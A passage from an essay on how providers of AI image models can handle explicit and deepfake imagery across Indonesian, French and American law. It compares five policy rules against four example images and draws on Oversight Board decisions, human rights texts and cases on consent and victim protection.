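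The Committee does not say how many traditions must support a moral principle. Indonesia could reply that Muslims, Christians and Hindus all have religious reasons to condemn pornography. *Justifying blasphemy laws* warns that the Committee may be reading an exclusively secularist worldview into the Covenant. That concern applies to pornography too. However, a law based on a widely shared moral principle can still punish people more than it needs to.

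European judges have given governments more discretion. In 1971 the British publisher Richard Handyside brought out *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex. An English court convicted him under the obscenity laws and ordered the seized copies destroyed. In the *Handyside case* in 1976, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of his freedom of expression, even though most other member states had let the book circulate. The judges saw no uniform European conception of morals, and they thought national authorities were better placed than an international court to judge what morals required in their own countries. They therefore left each state a "margin of appreciation", meaning some room to decide for itself.

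The judges limited this margin by keeping the power to make the final ruling and by holding that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". They also stressed that the book was for readers aged 12 to 18, so restricting it to adults would have made little sense. A provider can restrict explicit pictures to adults, so *Handyside* is a weaker precedent for banning image 4 than it first appears.

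The UN Committee used to take a similar view. In a 1982 case about Finnish broadcasts on homosexuality, it accepted that public morals differ widely and left the authorities some discretion. In General comment No. 34, the Committee now rejects the margin of appreciation for free expression. France answers to both bodies, while Indonesia and the United States are outside the European system. A company's promise to follow "international human rights" therefore doesn't specify how much it will defer to a decency law.

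### What the UN asks of companies

The Covenant binds states. The main text for companies is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011, which are not legally binding. They hold companies responsible for respecting human rights wherever they operate, beyond what national law requires. Under Principle 23, companies should comply with all applicable laws, but also "seek ways to honour" human rights when requirements conflict. If local conditions make it impossible to respect human rights fully, a company should respect them as far as it can and be able to show its efforts.

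How a company can do both is unclear. *When national law conflicts with international human rights standards*, by Smit, Griffith and McCorquodale, draws on interviews with company representatives, mainly in-house lawyers, between June 2017 and May 2018. It cites UN guidance that distinguishes between laws that allow a company to act against human rights and laws that require it to. Under that guidance, a company should follow the higher standard if the law protects people too little. Where the law permits image 2, the provider should therefore refuse it, and refusing breaks no law.

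Indonesia bans image 1, the explicit picture of an adult who agreed, and image 4. This conflict is harder because the provider can't both obey the ban and supply the pictures. When the companies that Smit and colleagues studied faced such conflicts, some kept a global policy with local exemptions or complied only in part. Others challenged the law in court, delayed compliance, openly refused, or left the country.

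A provider would be overreacting if it left Indonesia because adults there can't get pornography from an image model. It could instead block explicit images there, except the medical and artistic ones that Article 407 exempts, and publish how many requests it refused because of the law so that Indonesian citizens could judge the ban's effects.

### The five rules applied to the four example images

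In the table, "make" means the rule lets the provider make the picture for an adult whose age the provider has checked. France and many American states require pornographic sites to check ages. The consent row uses the broad form of the rule.

| Rule | Image 1: explicit, real adult who agreed | Image 2: sexual deepfake without agreement | Image 3: no nudity, but exposes her | Image 4: explicit, invented adult |
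|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local law | Indonesia: refuse. France: make, with explicit consent. US: make unless obscene | Indonesia and France: refuse. US: no clear federal ban on making it | Indonesia and US: usually make. France: make, but sharing it unlabelled may be a crime | Indonesia: refuse. France: make. US: make unless obscene |
| Strictest law | Refuse in all three | Refuse in all three | Refuse in all three if it removes religious dress, as Australian law suggests | Refuse in all three |
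| Company values (current policies) | Generally refuse in all three | Refuse in all three | Depends on the company | Mostly refuse; xAI makes some nudity where the law allows |
| Human rights | Indonesia: refuse, but press for a narrower ban. France and US: make | Refuse in all three | Refuse in all three if it puts her at serious risk | Indonesia: refuse, but press for a narrower ban. France and US: make |
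| Consent | Indonesia: refuse. France and US: make, with proof of consent | Refuse in all three | Refuse in all three | Indonesia: refuse. France and US: make for adults who opt in |

Only the local-law rule could lead a provider to make image 2, and only in the United States. The TAKE IT DOWN Act may not apply when the model returns a deepfake only to the user who asked for it, although some state laws go further. This is a serious weakness in the local-law rule. No legislature requires anyone to make a sexual deepfake, so a provider that made one where the law didn't forbid it could not justify doing so as obedience to the law.

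The rules also give different results for images 1 and 4 in France and the United States. The strictest-law rule would deny adults there lawful pictures, including some that aren't pornographic. Russia bans positive portrayals of same-sex relationships, so a provider that applied the strictest law everywhere would have to refuse to draw two men kissing, even on a wedding card for a couple in Paris. Anyone who defends this rule as cautious has to explain why Russian legislators should decide which pictures people in other countries can have.

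Under their current policies, companies also refuse to make most of these pictures in France and the United States. A company may decline to make pornography, just as an illustrator may.

In Indonesia, nearly every rule leads the provider to refuse images 1 and 4, but the rules differ on whether the provider should object to the law. Under the human rights rule, the ban probably goes too far, and the provider should press for a narrower one. Under the consent rule, countries may set different limits on explicitness, so the provider can obey without objecting. This makes the consent rule easier for Indonesian officials to accept, but it offers less to Indonesian artists who think the law is wrong.

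Image 3 shows how the human rights rule differs from the consent rule. A provider following the human rights rule would need to know what danger the image poses to the woman pictured, whereas a provider following the consent rule would need to know only whether she agreed. That danger can be extreme. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) cites a report that a father and uncle in Pakistan's Kohistan region shot an 18-year-old woman dead after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral.

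The broad consent rule has a drawback too, since it would stop a user from brightening a group photograph until everyone in it had agreed. A provider could instead require consent only for realistic edits that change a real person's clothes or put someone else beside her. Software can recognise those edits without any information about local customs. This narrower rule would have covered the Kohistan photograph if someone had made it with an image model. It would miss some other images that Chayn's interviewees feared, such as a picture of a woman dancing.

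### What the Oversight Board said about consent

Meta has committed itself to the Guiding Principles, so its Oversight Board judges the company's decisions by the three conditions in Article 19(3). In the 2024 decision, the Board applied them to two AI-made nude pictures, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one, and concluded that both had to be removed.

The Indian picture was a deepfake that showed a woman from behind, with her face visible. A user reported it as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then automatically closed the appeal too. The picture did not break Meta's rule on adult nudity, which forbids close-ups of bare buttocks, because it was not a close-up. The Oversight Board observed that the picture would have complied with Meta's rules if the woman had agreed to it. Only her lack of consent explained what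 was wrong with the picture, and a rule about explicitness did not cover that.

The Board held that removal protects the rights of others, including the Article 17 right to privacy, which it read as covering control over how images of oneself are created and released. It also cited the right to health and freedom from discrimination, since nearly all the victims are women or girls. It rejected labelling as a milder alternative because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the picture, not only from believing it is real. The user who posted the American picture said they meant to entertain people. The Board did not want the rule to depend on malice, because many people post such pictures for fun, followers or money.

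Meta still needed a way to know that someone had not agreed. Its rule on intimate images relied on signs such as a vengeful caption, press reports of a leak, or a complaint from the person shown. The Board recommended treating evidence of AI manipulation as another sign. It also considered having Meta presume that every intimate image, real or fabricated, was non-consensual unless something showed otherwise. It decided against this because Meta would have removed a lot of permitted material and Meta's automated tools could not have applied the presumption.

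In a later case, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, the Oversight Board found that Meta had not meaningfully adopted its advice. The case concerned an eight-second Instagram clip of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear briefly visible. A user reported that the clip was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. Meta left the clip up for adults, saying it had no indication that she was "a real person", because she had not reported it herself. The Board overturned the decision and called AI-generated impersonation non-consensual by default.

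Presuming that the person pictured hasn't consented suits an image model better than a social network. A network has to sort through huge numbers of finished pictures, and each time it wrongly removes one, it deletes something a person has said. An image model's provider sees the request and the uploaded photograph before the new picture exists. If it wrongly assumes that the woman in the photograph hasn't agreed, the usual result is an extra step for her or a refusal for the user.

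### Proving that someone agreed

A provider that declines to sexualise any real person can refuse image 2 without proof of anyone's consent. It needs that proof only if it wants to offer image 1.

A provider could have the person pictured record a short live video, compare her face with the uploaded photograph, and let her approve the finished picture before anyone else receives it. This would stop a man who has only a photograph of his colleague, but not a violent partner who stands behind the camera and tells her what to do, because the check can't show that she was free to refuse. She may also change her mind later. The provider can then stop making new pictures of her, but it can't recall files that users have already saved.

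Image 4 raises the opposite problem, since an "invented" adult may resemble a real one. Catching every accidental likeness would require a searchable collection of everyone's faces, which could do more harm than the lookalikes. The Oversight Board considered a much smaller system that would match only the faces of people who opted in, but rejected it over concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias.

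Proof of consent can also endanger the person who gave it. Under Article 8 of Indonesia's Pornography Law, a prosecutor could use a signed record that satisfies European regulators as evidence that the woman in image 1 agreed to appear. A provider that offers the image should keep as little as it can, such as a confirmation that the consent check succeeded, stored separately from her name. European regulators expect providers to be able to prove consent, so they would need to accept proof that reveals as little as possible. Some providers may reasonably decide that the risk is too high to offer image 1, although that would hurt performers who want to license their likeness.

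### Is a consent rule a Western export?

Courts outside Europe and North America also support the principle of consent. Media Defence describes a 2016 case involving Roshanara Ebrahim, who lost her Miss World Kenya title after an ex-boyfriend distributed nude photographs of her. Kenya's High Court held that she had not given up her right to privacy by taking the pictures, and ordered him to pay damages. In 2023 the Delhi High Court required online services to remove all intimate images of a woman who had sued, not just those at the links she had listed. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights also treats sharing intimate images without consent as a punishable offence. These rulings don't show what most Kenyans or Indians think, but they make it hard to call consent a foreign principle.

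Chayn and experts consulted by the Oversight Board have argued that equating intimacy with nudity is a Western habit, and the label fits that habit better than it fits a consent rule. The objection that a consent rule is Western would be fair if the rule covered only nudity, but a rule that also covers image 3 protects women who are unprotected under most Western laws.

A harder version of the objection concerns who gets to consent. In some communities a family's honour belongs to all its members, and a father may think he should have a say over his daughter's picture. The consent rule leaves the decision to her alone, and a provider should admit that this is not neutral. But the Covenant gives the right to privacy to each person, and relatives are among the people the women in Chayn's study had most reason to fear.

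The rule is also more modest because, as in Benn's view, consent is necessary but not always sufficient. Indonesia can therefore still forbid image 1.

### Does it override democratic law?

A provider that supplies image 1 or image 4 in Indonesia overrides Indonesian law, and the consent rule doesn't require it to supply either. Refusing image 2 in a country that permits it doesn't override that country's law, because people who are legally free to make the picture still have no right to a company's help.

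This reply is weaker if every large provider refuses, since that comes close to a ban. A near-ban on image 2 is welcome, and few voters would object. But the broad form of the rule also limits ordinary pictures, so if every large provider adopts it, they have good reason to publish it, explain refusals and let users appeal.

### Satire and news

Satirists don't ask politicians for permission, so a consent rule needs exceptions like those in French law and the Danish draft. The UN Human Rights Committee places an especially high value on uninhibited debate about public figures, and says that insulting one is not enough to justify a penalty. A provider could allow caricature of anyone in public life, and realistic scenes that are plainly absurd, while still refusing realistic sexual pictures. *South Park* would then have to draw its naked president or create him with costumes. This is a real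 loss to satire, but a small one compared with giving everyone a tool for making fake nudes of women in politics under the pretext of humor.

Limits on image models threaten news reporting less than removal rules on platforms do, because journalists rarely need to fabricate a picture of a real event. They may want a model to sharpen a photograph of a prisoner or blur his face. The provider can allow edits that add no sexual content and don't change what he is wearing or who is beside him.

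Consent also protects journalism. Media Defence cites the case of Khadija Ismayilova, an Azerbaijani journalist who was secretly filmed in her bedroom and whose videos appeared online. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights held that Azerbaijan had failed to investigate properly and violated both her privacy and her freedom of expression.

### When the law would expose a victim

An Indonesian user who is refused a picture loses some entertainment or an artwork, which is far less serious than the years in prison a woman could face if the provider obeys a police demand for her name. Suppose a woman willingly made a private video, someone uses an image model to alter it, and the result spreads. She asks the provider to block further copies. Her request identifies her as the person in the video, and the police want to see the request.

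Indonesian authorities could make such a demand under the 2020 regulation behind the Grok block, which also requires online services to give law enforcement access to data. Police are not widely known to have used it to find a woman in an AI image. But an earlier case in China shows the danger of handing over a user's identity. Yahoo gave Chinese authorities account information that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao, who was sentenced in 2005 to ten years in prison for emailing a government instruction to a foreign website. Yahoo said it had to follow local law.

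The international texts give different answers. Under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, as Smit and colleagues quote them, a company should honour human rights only as far as it can without violating domestic law. Read literally, that favours handing over the name. The United Nations principles defer less to domestic law. Under them, companies should treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as seriously as a legal duty, and deal first with harms that are most severe or impossible to reverse. Whether jailing one woman counts as a gross abuse is open to argument, but her prison sentence would be harder to repair than a fine for the company.

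A provider can do most of the work of protecting victims before anyone demands its records, since it can't hand over records it doesn't have. It could let people block a picture without giving a name. StopNCII, run by SWGfL, already works in a similar way. It turns an intimate picture into a digital fingerprint on the owner's device, and participating platforms use the fingerprint to find copies without receiving the original. The provider can also keep complaint files, and staff with access to them, out of countries that prosecute victims, and delete the files once it has blocked the picture.

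If the police ask anyway, the provider should first check whether the law requires it to answer. It can read the demand narrowly, insist on a court order, and tell the woman so that she can find a lawyer. European data protection law gives it another ground for delay, because a foreign court order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad. If these steps fail and the charge is that she appeared in her own picture, the provider should refuse to identify her and accept the penalty. This departs from the local-law rule, but it is defensible because identifying her would harm her far more than the penalty would harm the company. The provider should still help the police find whoever spread the picture, as long as its answer doesn't expose her.

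A provider should still follow some reporting laws that might harm a victim. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, which passes reports to the police. A 16-year-old like S.K. in Maryland, who shared a sexual video of herself, could therefore be the subject of a report. But these reports also lead the police to children whom adults are abusing, and a company can't reliably tell from a file which child needs rescuing. It should report the material and note when the sender appears to be the child shown. Prosecutors and legislators are then responsible for protecting that child from a charge.

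Leaving a country is the last resort. It frees the provider from orders it can't obey in good conscience, but the pictures its model has already made remain. It may also take away the reporting form that women there would have used to stop new ones.
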